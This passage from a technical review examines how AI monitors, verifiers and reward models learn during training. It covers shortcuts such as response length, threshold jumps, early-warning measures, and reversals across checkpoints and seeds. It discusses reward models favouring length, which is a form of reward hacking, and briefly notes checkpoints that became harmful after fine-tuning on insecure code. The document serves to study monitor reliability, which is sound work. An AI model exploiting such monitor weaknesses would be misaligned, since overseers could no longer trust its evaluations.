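To test whether the specialised heads mattered, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. With the penalty applied throughout training, the model scored 0.67 on the grammar test after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.74 without it. Rewarding such attention instead left the grammar score at 0.74 and worsened the loss from 1.77 to 2.39.

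They then removed the penalty at different points in training. Removing it after 3,000 steps did no harm, and the model was slightly better than one that had never had the penalty, though this advantage faded with longer training. Removing it around step 6,000 did the most harm, leaving models substantially worse on every measure at step 100,000. Removing it later did only limited damage.

At step 6,000, with grammatical attention suppressed, the model was switching to an alternative way of using context, not going through the grammar transition, and the switch was lowering its loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad optimiser update during any such change can do lasting damage. This is a hypothesis, and the learning-rate schedule may offer another explanation, because the rate was still rising until step 10,000. The study is a reason to be wary of changing a monitor's loss or data in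 the middle of a steep rise, but the evidence comes from one intervention on a different kind of model.

### A reward model whose thresholds move in steps

More direct evidence comes from Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, who followed reward models through their own training. Their data recorded not only which of two responses people preferred but by how much, on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The model gives each response a reward, and s is the difference between the two. Six learned thresholds cut the line of possible differences into seven segments, one for each level. For a segment between thresholds a and b,

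P(level) = σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)

Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. Without a penalty, the loss can keep falling just because the rewards and thresholds grow, so the researchers added one equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds.

The thresholds settled quickly with λ = 1 and grew without limit with λ = 0. With λ = 0.1, they alternated between holding steady and shifting rapidly. The outermost thresholds, which mark off the strongest preferences, made the largest jumps. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the weights were also less stable and the reward predictions less reliable during these shifts, so they did not evaluate checkpoints from these periods. In their explanation, a better arrangement requires several thresholds to move together, which small separate adjustments can't achieve.

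The learning rate schedule is an unlikely cause of the steps, because the rate was constant for the thresholds and changed smoothly for the rest of the model. The other conditions are harder to meet. The researchers show the steps in one representative run, used a single seed for all their experiments, and don't say how much less reliable the predictions became. Leaving out the affected checkpoints was a sensible precaution, but as a result the benchmark scores don't measure how much harm using one would do.

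The thresholds can jump without the model getting better at telling which response is better. Suppose the three upper thresholds are 1, 2 and 3, and one response's reward exceeds the other's by 2.5. The pair falls in the segment for level 2. If the top threshold drops to 2.4, the pair moves to level 3, although neither reward has changed. The model still prefers the same response, because its preference depends only on which reward is higher.

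The held-out rewards suggest that much of the movement was of this kind. In runs with λ at 0.1 and 1, average rewards converged early and then stayed constant, between 0 and 2 for preferred responses and between −1 and −2 for rejected ones. If the margin between them was flat while the thresholds jumped, the model was probably changing how it labelled the strength of a preference rather than getting better at recognising the preferred response. In that case, the reported loss of reliability may have affected the predicted strengths more than the rankings. A plot of ranking accuracy through one of the jumps would show whether it did.

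The same models showed no sign of grokking. They eventually predicted the exact level about 85% of the time on the training data, but about 55% of the time on held-out data, where the average error had levelled off.

### Internal signals that come before accuracy

If a mechanism forms gradually before it affects a model's answers, measuring it could give advance notice of the change in those answers. A progress measure is a number computed from a model's internals that changes continuously as the mechanism forms. Researchers usually find one by analysing the finished model, then compute it for earlier checkpoints. As Barez and colleagues warn, nearly all the evidence for early warning is therefore retrospective. Someone who already knows what the model learned has a much easier task than someone watching a run in progress.

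Golwala tested a measure that doesn't require this knowledge. The inter/intra-class distance ratio, or ILDR, uses the activations in the model's second-to-last layer on held-out examples:

ILDR = mean squared distance between class centres / mean squared distance of examples from their own class centre

The ratio is high when examples with the same answer form tight clusters that are far apart. Golwala fixed a rule before the main experiments that raised a flag when the ratio passed 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the flag appeared 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with an average lead of 950 steps and a standard deviation of 250. The total size of the weights, a more familiar signal, changed about 450 steps too late.

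On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the lead was 14,800 steps out of 20,200. The flag gave no lead when training data was plentiful. It came at the same time as the jump when the training set held half of the multiplication pairs, and 500 steps after the jump when it held 40%.

The lead also overstates how early the flag came, because Golwala measured it to the point where accuracy passed 95%, not to where accuracy began to rise. In five further runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7% to 99%. Guessing would give about 1%, so accuracy had already begun to rise in every run, and part of the lead was the time it took to reach 95%. Because accuracy varied so much between runs, the flag is also a poor signal for stopping training.

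A verifier has only two classes, correct and incorrect, so its ILDR would resemble the rescaled mean margin, but computed on activations instead of output scores. It would need the same held-out labels as AUC. We don't know whether it would move any earlier, because Golwala tested only algorithmic tasks with clear-cut classes.

### How few curves of monitors exist

Very few published curves could settle whether monitors go through transitions. That would take held-out AUC or margin, measured at closely spaced checkpoints over several seeds. The FABSVer curves instead show rewards during training, and Afsharrad and colleagues plot thresholds and held-out rewards for only one seed.

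*RM-R1* (2025) plots reward on the training task for a 14-billion-parameter reward model that writes out its reasoning before it judges. When reinforcement learning began from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the reward fell sharply near the end of training, possibly because of overfitting. When the model first learned from examples of good reasoning, the reward rose smoothly. Neither curve shows a sudden improvement, and neither shows what happened to accuracy on new examples.

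*Icon²* (2025) gives figures for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward, and reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which this reward is higher for the preferred response. The paper compares two ways of generating the pairs for a Qwen2 model. One used opposing instructions to produce the good and bad responses, and the other steered the model's internal activations.

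| Training step | Opposing instructions | Steered activations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

*Icon²* interprets the rapid climb to 0.99 as a warning that the model had found superficial cues. That is plausible, since opposing instructions may leave obvious traces in the wording. But pairs that differed more in real quality would also be easier to learn, and five checkpoints with a thresholded score can't show which explanation is right. Adding more checkpoints wouldn't be enough either, because even a rise that met all four conditions would show only that a monitor had become better at predicting the labels, which it can do by learning a shortcut.

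## Why shortcuts are usually learned before correctness

Length is the usual example of a shortcut. If the correct solutions in a verifier's training set tend to be long, length predicts the label "correct", but padding a wrong solution doesn't make it right. A verifier that scores the padded solution higher than the original has learned the shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks. In deployment, it carries none. For a monitor, the core part has to mean the signs of correctness that the monitor can detect, because correctness itself would determine every accurate label and leave nothing for the spurious part to add. For example, a proof's length tells a verifier something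 about the label if the verifier can't follow the proof, but adds nothing if it follows the proof perfectly.

Label noise, or wrong labels, is a separate problem from shortcuts. Relabelling solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning would remove the noise, but correct solutions might still be longer on average, so the monitor could still use length as a shortcut. The two problems overlap when labelling errors follow a pattern, such as when annotators favour long answers regardless of quality.

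A legitimate cue still predicts correctness when the monitor is in use. A two-line answer to a problem with six cases is probably incomplete, so a monitor may reasonably mark it down. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Long Way to Go* that longer answers may be more informative. Length can therefore be a legitimate cue for one policy's outputs but a shortcut for those of a policy that pads its answers.

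On a balanced test, a monitor that can't judge the solutions makes different errors from one that relies on their length. The first classifies about half the solutions correctly, whether or not length agrees with correctness. The second classifies nearly all of them correctly when length agrees with correctness and nearly all incorrectly when it doesn't.

### Testing where the shortcut fails

A conflict set consists of test items on which the shortcut and correctness give opposite answers. For length, it would hold short correct solutions and long incorrect ones. The best-known example is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that answers "follows"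 whenever the conclusion reuses the premise's words gets only the first case right.

This word-overlap shortcut works well on MNLI, the dataset the models learned from. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model can handle them by learning a second shortcut about the word "not" rather than dropping the overlap shortcut.

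HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, that test the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the pairs. Four models that did well on the ordinary MNLI test were almost perfect on that half, but mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, scored 0% when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom. It probably had the necessary skill, since other research had found that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe.

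The right answer to every conflict item in HANS is "does not follow", so a model that always answered "follows" would get the same scores as one that relied on word overlap. The MNLI results show that these four models don't always answer "follows". A monitor's conflict set should include both correct and incorrect outputs, so that it can directly rule out a monitor that always gives the same answer.

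### A model with two features

A small logistic model shows why training can find the shortcut first. Let y be +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. The shortcut feature equals y on 90% of items and −y on the rest. The correctness feature equals 0.2y on every item, so it is always right but faint. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

score = w_s × shortcut + w_c × correctness, with loss = log(1 + e^(−y × score))

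Both weights start at zero, where the model gives every item a probability of 0.5. The first update raises them in proportion to these gradients (with the sign reversed, since training goes downhill):

- shortcut: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.4
- correctness: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

After this step, the shortcut's effect on the score is 20 times larger, not four times, because the model multiplies each weight by the size of its feature again. Overall accuracy is already 90%, but accuracy on the conflict set is 0%.

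The shortcut then slows the learning of correctness. Once the model is fairly confident about the 90% of items the shortcut gets right, those items contribute little to the gradient. With a learning rate of 1, the gradient for the correctness weight falls from 0.1 to about 0.034 by step 30, and half of what remains comes from the conflict items, which also push the shortcut weight down.

A conflict item flips to the right answer when the two contributions are equal, that is, when 0.2 × w_c = w_s. By then the shortcut weight is changing so slowly that one can treat it as stationary, which means the upward push from the agreeing items balances the downward push from the conflict items:

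0.9 × σ(−2w_s) = 0.1 × 0.5

The solution is w_s = ½ ln 17, or about 1.42, which makes w_c about 7.1. Running gradient descent gives approximately these values, with the flip near step 250:

| Step | Shortcut weight | Correctness weight | Margin on conflict items | Overall accuracy | Conflict-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 90% | 0% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 1.4 | −1.7 | 90% | 0% |
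| 100 | 1.75 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 90% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.50 | 6.1 | −0.3 | 90% | 0% |
| 300 | 1.37 | 8.1 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.17 | 14.8 | 1.8 | 100% | 100% |

Here the margin is 0.2 × w_c − w_s, which is positive when the model gets conflict items right. At the flip, overall accuracy gains only 10 points, while conflict-set accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. Overall AUC is even less useful because it is 0.99 from the first step, when the faint correctness feature already puts items with the same shortcut value in the right order. The jump in conflict-set accuracy is another case of steady progress crossing a cut-off. The margin falls until about step 30 and then rises for more than 200 steps before any verdict changes.

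The shortcut weight settles towards ln 3, about 1.10, rather than returning to zero, and the model gets conflict items right only because the correctness weight has become larger. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious features were stronger or simpler, and they kept the spurious features even after fully learning the core one. But the two phases of learning were not always separable, so real training need not be as orderly as the table.

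The shortcut is not always learned first. In the toy model, the correctness feature would contribute more than the shortcut from the start if its size were above about 0.89. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how easily the network can use it. Networks sometimes rely on the less predictive of two features because it is more available. Length is much more available to a language model than the validity of a proof.

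### What the toy model leaves out

The toy's correctness feature is present from the beginning and never wrong. A real monitor has to build such a feature out of many others, and the feature will make mistakes. Suppose the feature identifies correctness on only 85% of items, and its mistakes are unrelated to the shortcut's. When the two disagree, the shortcut predicts the label more accurately, so a monitor that minimises its loss will follow the shortcut however long it trains.

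The toy items are also identical apart from the label and the shortcut, whereas real ones vary. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that this variation can keep a shortcut influential after training has finished. They study linear networks trained with squared error on data that falls into clusters. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the speed of learning λ and the final weight w for a cluster are

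λ = v + πm² and w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. Take m = 1 and v = 0.25, and compare a cluster of shortcut-consistent items with 45% of the data to a cluster of conflict items with 5%. The first has a speed of 0.70 and a final weight of 0.64, and the second has 0.30 and 0.17. With no variance, both final weights would be 1.

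Lim and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger networks on image tasks. They also note that a network can fit the few conflict items in its training set almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. A falling training loss on conflict items is therefore poor evidence that the network has stopped relying on the shortcut. Neither model covers pretraining, which may give a monitor a usable representation of correctness before its own training starts.

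### Length in reward models

Most of the evidence on monitors themselves is about response length. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They compared each model with a rule that always prefers the longer response.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
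| Accuracy of "prefer the longer" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Length predicted the preferences only weakly, but the rewards correlated strongly with length. For the last two rows, the researchers removed training pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, the model trained on the remaining pairs did barely better than guessing. This suggests that the original model had learned little besides length, although the new one also had less data to learn from. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed.

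Singhal and colleagues measured how easy each pair was for the models by averaging its margin, the preferred response's reward minus the other's, over five epochs (passes through the data). Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs the models got right by a large margin, and the shorter one in pairs they got wrong by a large margin.

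This is what we would expect if reward models learned to use length first, but it doesn't establish the order. The researchers excluded the first epoch from the averages because it was noisy, and reward models often train for only one epoch. Reward models also don't always favor longer responses. The scores of one trained on judgments of harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because short refusals are often harmless.

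*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence on timing. In direct preference optimization, the policy is also the reward model, so its answers show what the reward favours. In the dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the model was writing answers almost twice as long as before. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point and did not improve over the rest of the two epochs.

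Park and colleagues also trained a version with a correction for length:

loss = −log σ(margin + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

When the preferred response is longer, the extra term already explains part of the preference, so the model learns less from that pair than from one where the preferred response is shorter. In effect, the correction gives more weight to conflict items. The corrected version's answers grew little at first, and its win rate rose throughout training and ended higher than the standard version's. This supports the idea that early reliance on length had kept the standard version from learning subtler features. GPT-4 favours long answers, which probably inflated the standard version's early peak but makes the corrected version's win more convincing.

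The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the original data, but on the trained model's own answers, length explained between 30% and 46% of the variance in reward. A test on held-out preference pairs might therefore have missed the reward's dependence on length.

Newer work does more to extend the list of cues than to establish when models learn them. *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting, expressions of confidence and template-like phrases, and notes that many remedies target a predefined list of shortcuts. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a classifier used as a reward had access only to a text's length and topics, and its scores correlated with length at 0.92 to 0.98. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, for surface features that predict the preferred response. A teacherly opening predicted it in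 the maths part, and markdown headers predicted it in the factual part. In another part, length and formatting predicted the rejected responses. *UNMASK* did not test any reward model on these data, so we don't know which cues models use. But a monitor that used these cues would score well on the benchmark for the wrong reason.

### Memorised answers and familiar wording

Maths verifiers can learn a different shortcut. Cobbe and colleagues found that when they had few training problems, their verifier was no better than fine-tuning the policy. They believe it memorised the right answers faster than it learned what correct reasoning looks like. Each problem came with 100 solutions, so even a single epoch repeated the same right answer many times. The 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer problems than the 6-billion-parameter one to overtake fine-tuning.

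A verifier that relies on memorised answers fails differently from one that relies on length. Memorised answers predict correctness perfectly on the training problems but don't help on new ones, so the verifier's accuracy on new problems should be about chance, not below it. A conflict set would not distinguish memorisation from lack of skill, but comparing the verifier's accuracy on new solutions to old problems with its accuracy on new problems would. The explanation is also a hypothesis about learning speed inferred from final results at different dataset sizes, since Cobbe and colleagues did not plot memorisation against reasoning during training. They found that a small verifier worked well with a much larger policy, and suspected that verifiers often use coarse heuristics.

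How a monitor computes its score can also decide which cues it learns. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit and implicit reward models that started from the same language model and had the same data and loss. An explicit reward model takes a weighted sum of the activations after the whole response. An implicit one compares the probability of the response with its probability before training:

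explicit reward = u · h and implicit reward = β log(π(response) / π_ref(response))

Here h is the vector of activations, u is the vector of weights, π is the current language model, π_ref is the original language model, and β is a constant.

When a training update on a chosen and a rejected response changes only u, the explicit reward of a new response rises in proportion to h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected). Activations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward too. The implicit reward, however, depends on the exact tokens, so a paraphrase with different words can lose reward because it competes with the chosen words for probability. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed activations, an implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 0.5 throughout training, even as the model fits the training set perfectly.

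In a simple experiment, explicit and implicit models were trained to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds scored perfectly on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 1.00, but the implicit ones scored about 0.02. An accuracy so far below 0.5 shows that the implicit models had learned something that made them prefer disagreement when the wording changed.

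Differences were smaller on realistic data. The table averages six language models, each trained with three seeds:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Similar data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | Maths in other wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
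| Maths | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Explicit and implicit models trained on maths had similar held-out accuracy, but the implicit models were close to guessing once the wording changed. After training on chat, however, implicit models did better than explicit ones on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. They also found evidence against a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce correct responses as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding a route through a graph, implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy without producing a single one.

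These results show that two monitors can train on the same data and only one of them learn a shortcut. Because the results come from the end of training, they don't show which cue the monitors learned first.

### Whether longer training removes a shortcut

In the toy model, patience is enough. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested this on text classifiers, not monitors, using the word-overlap part of HANS. They compared models after one epoch and after six, and report the median of six runs, which matters because scores on HANS vary widely between seeds. Treating "follows" as the positive verdict, one can work out Youden's J from their figures:

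| Model | Epochs | Ordinary test | Overlap right | Overlap wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 0.01 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 0.19 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 0.81 |
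| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

RoBERTa-base behaved much like the toy model. Its accuracy rose by 67 points on conflict items but by 1.2 points on the ordinary test.

A model can come to rely less on a shortcut without getting much better at the task. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting accuracy on conflict items from accuracy on consistent ones. BERT-base had the largest drop in this gap, from 93.7 points to 18.5, but much of the drop came from getting more of the consistent items wrong. Its J barely changed, so it hadn't learned what to use instead of word overlap.

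The benefit also varied with the task. Six epochs of training raised accuracy on conflict items in paraphrase recognition from 9.3% to 21.9% for RoBERTa-base and from 17.5% to 35.1% for ELECTRA-base, another language model. ELECTRA-base improved only from 53.7% to 54.6% in deciding whether a passage answered a question.

Longer training may not make a monitor rely less on shortcuts, since the standard version of Park and colleagues' model stopped improving after its early gains. Using a larger model seems more likely to help, since RoBERTa-large already scored 81.4% on conflict items after one epoch. But when Singhal and colleagues moved from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy improved only slightly, and they did not report whether the larger model relied less on length.

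### How reliable a cue has to be

A model should rely less on a shortcut that often fails. In the toy model, lowering the shortcut's agreement with the label from 90% to 70% brings the flip forward from about step 250 to about step 45. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied a cue's reliability in this way, though they studied agents rather than monitors. Their agent learned through reinforcement learning to answer factual questions with web search and maths questions with a code interpreter. The cue was an instruction about how to format the final answer, and it had no bearing on which tool was needed. They then added the cue to maths questions and measured how much more often the agent searched the web.

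| Share of cued training questions that went with search | Extra searches, harder maths | Extra searches, grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect mostly vanished somewhere between 80% and 70%. Yang and colleagues call this a threshold but leave open whether it holds for other cues or longer training. Their comparison used one cue, one seed and 30 training steps per run. Based on the toy model, the apparent threshold could result from stopping every run at the same step. If a weaker shortcut fades sooner, the threshold would change with the length of training.

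The same study complicates the idea that shortcuts precede competence. The agent learned to respond to cues attached to factual questions, where its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but cues had little effect when attached to maths questions, where accuracy stayed nearly flat. The agent seems to have needed a useful habit of searching the web before a cue could trigger searches where they weren't needed. The cue's meaning also mattered, since cues that looked like code added at most 3.5 points of unnecessary searching, even when attached to the factual questions.

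Developers of monitors should not treat 80% as a safe limit. The reward models learned to prefer the longer response even though that rule was right on only 56% to 63% of the pairs in their data. This is far below the level at which the agent's shortcut disappeared. The reward models had trouble learning anything from most of their training pairs, so they learned little else that could outweigh even a weak cue.

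## Whether the ability lasts across checkpoints and training runs

A language model can learn to do a task instead of copying a shallow pattern, then lose that ability and regain it several times. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed four models through pretraining and found that they switched between the two behaviors, sometimes from one checkpoint to the next. The toy model of a length shortcut has no such reversals, since its conflict items flip to the right answer once and stay right. If real monitors behave more like the four language models, a developer would need to keep testing after the ability first appears.

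### Reversals during pretraining

The four models were OLMo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 billion and 70 billion. Their developers publish the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues reported hundreds of checkpoints for OLMo3 and over 40 for Apertus. The Chinchilla rule is a common guide to the most efficient amount of training text for a model's size. All four models trained on 9 to 90 times that amount, so too little training can't explain their failures.

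In each of the six tests, a tempting pattern conflicts with the real task, much as in a conflict set. All but the intuitive-answer test begin with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Example | Shallow answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | The examples label praise "Negative"; the new review is favourable | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answer | Every example has the answer 83; the new problem is −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
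| Successive answers | The answers run 1, 2, 3; the new problem is 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Plausible claims | The examples are obviously true or false; the new claim is that Mercury's day is longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more; what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona | The examples are some 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure; the question asks for that person's doctor | None set | The doctor's name |

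The most striking reversal came on the successive-answers test. OLMo3-32B got 81% of the arithmetic problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. It trained on less than 1% more text between one checkpoint and the next. With 494 problems, the sampling error on a score of 81% is under 2 points. Each score averages four random draws of the examples, so 0% means the model failed with all four.

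On the persona test, OLMo3-32B named Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model was steadier, but often because it kept following the pattern in the examples. When the examples repeated one answer, its accuracy at counting letters stayed near 0% throughout pretraining.

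### What is true against what sounds true

The plausible-claims test is closest to a monitor's job, because the model has to classify statements as true or false. The prompt contains easy examples, such as the Renaissance beginning in Japan (false) and crocodiles being reptiles (true). A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will get both test sets wrong, because one holds 287 surprising truths, such as silver conducting electricity better than copper, and the other holds 277 common misconceptions, such as frogs being reptiles.

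Accuracy on this test also rose and fell repeatedly. Wen and colleagues conclude that pretraining doesn't steadily improve a model's ability to tell truth from what merely sounds true. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain these swings, since a model would have to forget and relearn many facts within a short stretch of training.

A drift towards a constant verdict is harder to dismiss. The right answer is always "True" in the first set and always "False" in the second, so a model that started saying "True" more often would improve on one set and get worse on the other. Treating "True" as the positive verdict,

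J = accuracy on surprising truths + accuracy on misconceptions − 1

A model that scores 80% on surprising truths and 20% on misconceptions has a J of 0, because J is the sum of the two scores minus 1. Its ability to tell surprising truths from misconceptions has declined only if J falls. J is approximate here because the prompts differ, with 8 examples for surprising truths and 100 for misconceptions.

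The sample prompts suggest another possible shortcut, which is to repeat the most common label. The prompt for surprising truths opens with two false claims, and the prompt for misconceptions opens with two true ones. If the remaining examples lean the same way, a model that used this shortcut would fail just as one that judged by plausibility would.

### What the controls rule out

Wen and colleagues found that the models' scores did not swing on every test. Accuracy was stable throughout on ten ordinary datasets covering sentiment, topics, maths problems and general knowledge. A model that failed the flipped-labels test could still classify reviews when the labels were normal, so the swings came from a change in the rule it followed.

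The swings also appear in a continuous score, the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so they don't come from a cut-off turning smooth progress into jumps either. They aren't formatting errors, because on every test except the persona test, the researchers compared the probabilities of set answers instead of grading written responses.

To test whether any single update could sharply change the models' outputs, the researchers trained checkpoints for one more step on random pretraining text. The probabilities barely moved, even at a learning rate of 0.01. This rules out extreme sensitivity to single updates, but not instability that develops over many steps. If each step used 8 million tokens, the 20 billion tokens between two checkpoints would amount to 2,500 steps. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, a common way to smooth out training noise, reduced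 the swings but didn't remove them.

None of these controls involved training a model again. The four random draws changed only the examples in the prompt, so we don't know whether a retrained OLMo3 would reverse at the same points or as often.

### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general mechanisms compete for a model's limited capacity. The shallow ones form early, and the text in each stretch of training may determine which kind prevails.

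To test the part about text, they selected text from OLMo3's original training run that had moved the model towards the successive-answers pattern, and text that had moved it towards doing the arithmetic. They then continued training an intermediate 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on each selection. The model's behaviour settled in the intended direction both times, but it kept swinging when the text was chosen at random.

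This is good evidence that the data matters, although it covers one test and one starting checkpoint. The evidence about capacity is weaker. Larger models followed the real task more often after the same number of tokens, as expected if capacity were the limit. But larger models use more computation per token, and they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal computation. Repeating a run with the same data in the same order, and again with the data reshuffled, would show whether the reversals occur when the model trains on particular text.

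### From base checkpoints to monitors

Wen and colleagues did not train any monitors, so any lesson for monitors is an inference, based on the fact that developers usually build them by fine-tuning a pretrained model. If the starting checkpoint favours shallow patterns, the monitor might learn a shortcut, even though the same labels would have taught it to recognise correctness if it had started from a neighbouring checkpoint.

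Some of the paper's results suggest that fine-tuned models inherit differences between checkpoints. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned successive checkpoints on insecure code and then asked them unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers, while others became slightly less likely. In another experiment, the researchers used their tests to pick a strong OLMo3-32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the stronger checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the weaker one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the stronger checkpoint scored 53% and the weaker one 21% on resisting attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer. The stronger checkpoint also outscored the final pretraining checkpoint on both tests.

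More pretraining can make fine-tuning less effective for other reasons. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that, after instruction tuning, a small OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the same model with less pretraining.

The effect on monitors could still be smaller than these results suggest. In the arithmetic tests, the shallow pattern fits every example in the prompt, but a monitor's training data usually contains some conflict items and far more examples than a prompt can hold.

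A developer also can't assume a base checkpoint that resists one shortcut will resist others. On the flipped-labels test, the scores of OLMo3 checkpoints on two sets of film reviews correlated at only 0.43, and their scores on sentiment and topic classification were almost unrelated. Internal measurements didn't reliably identify the good checkpoints either. Wen and colleagues tried several measures of how complex a model's activations and gradients were, choosing the best layer for each. The average correlations with performance ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers reached 0.4 when the best layer was chosen in the same way.

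### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Monitors trained to completion on the same data and from the same pretrained model may still behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the classic demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on the ordinary test always fell between 83.6% and 84.8%.

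The runs differed widely on HANS, the conflict set for the word-overlap shortcut. When two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Across all the word-overlap items, J was about 0 in the worst run and about 0.5 in the best. Scores on the ordinary test did not distinguish the better runs from the worse ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so which one a run reaches depends on small chance differences.

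Repeating the pretraining with a new seed adds more variation than changing only the fine-tuning seed. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), two models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds agreed on 88.3% of the HANS items that contradict the shortcut. When their pretraining seeds differed too, they agreed on 81.9%.

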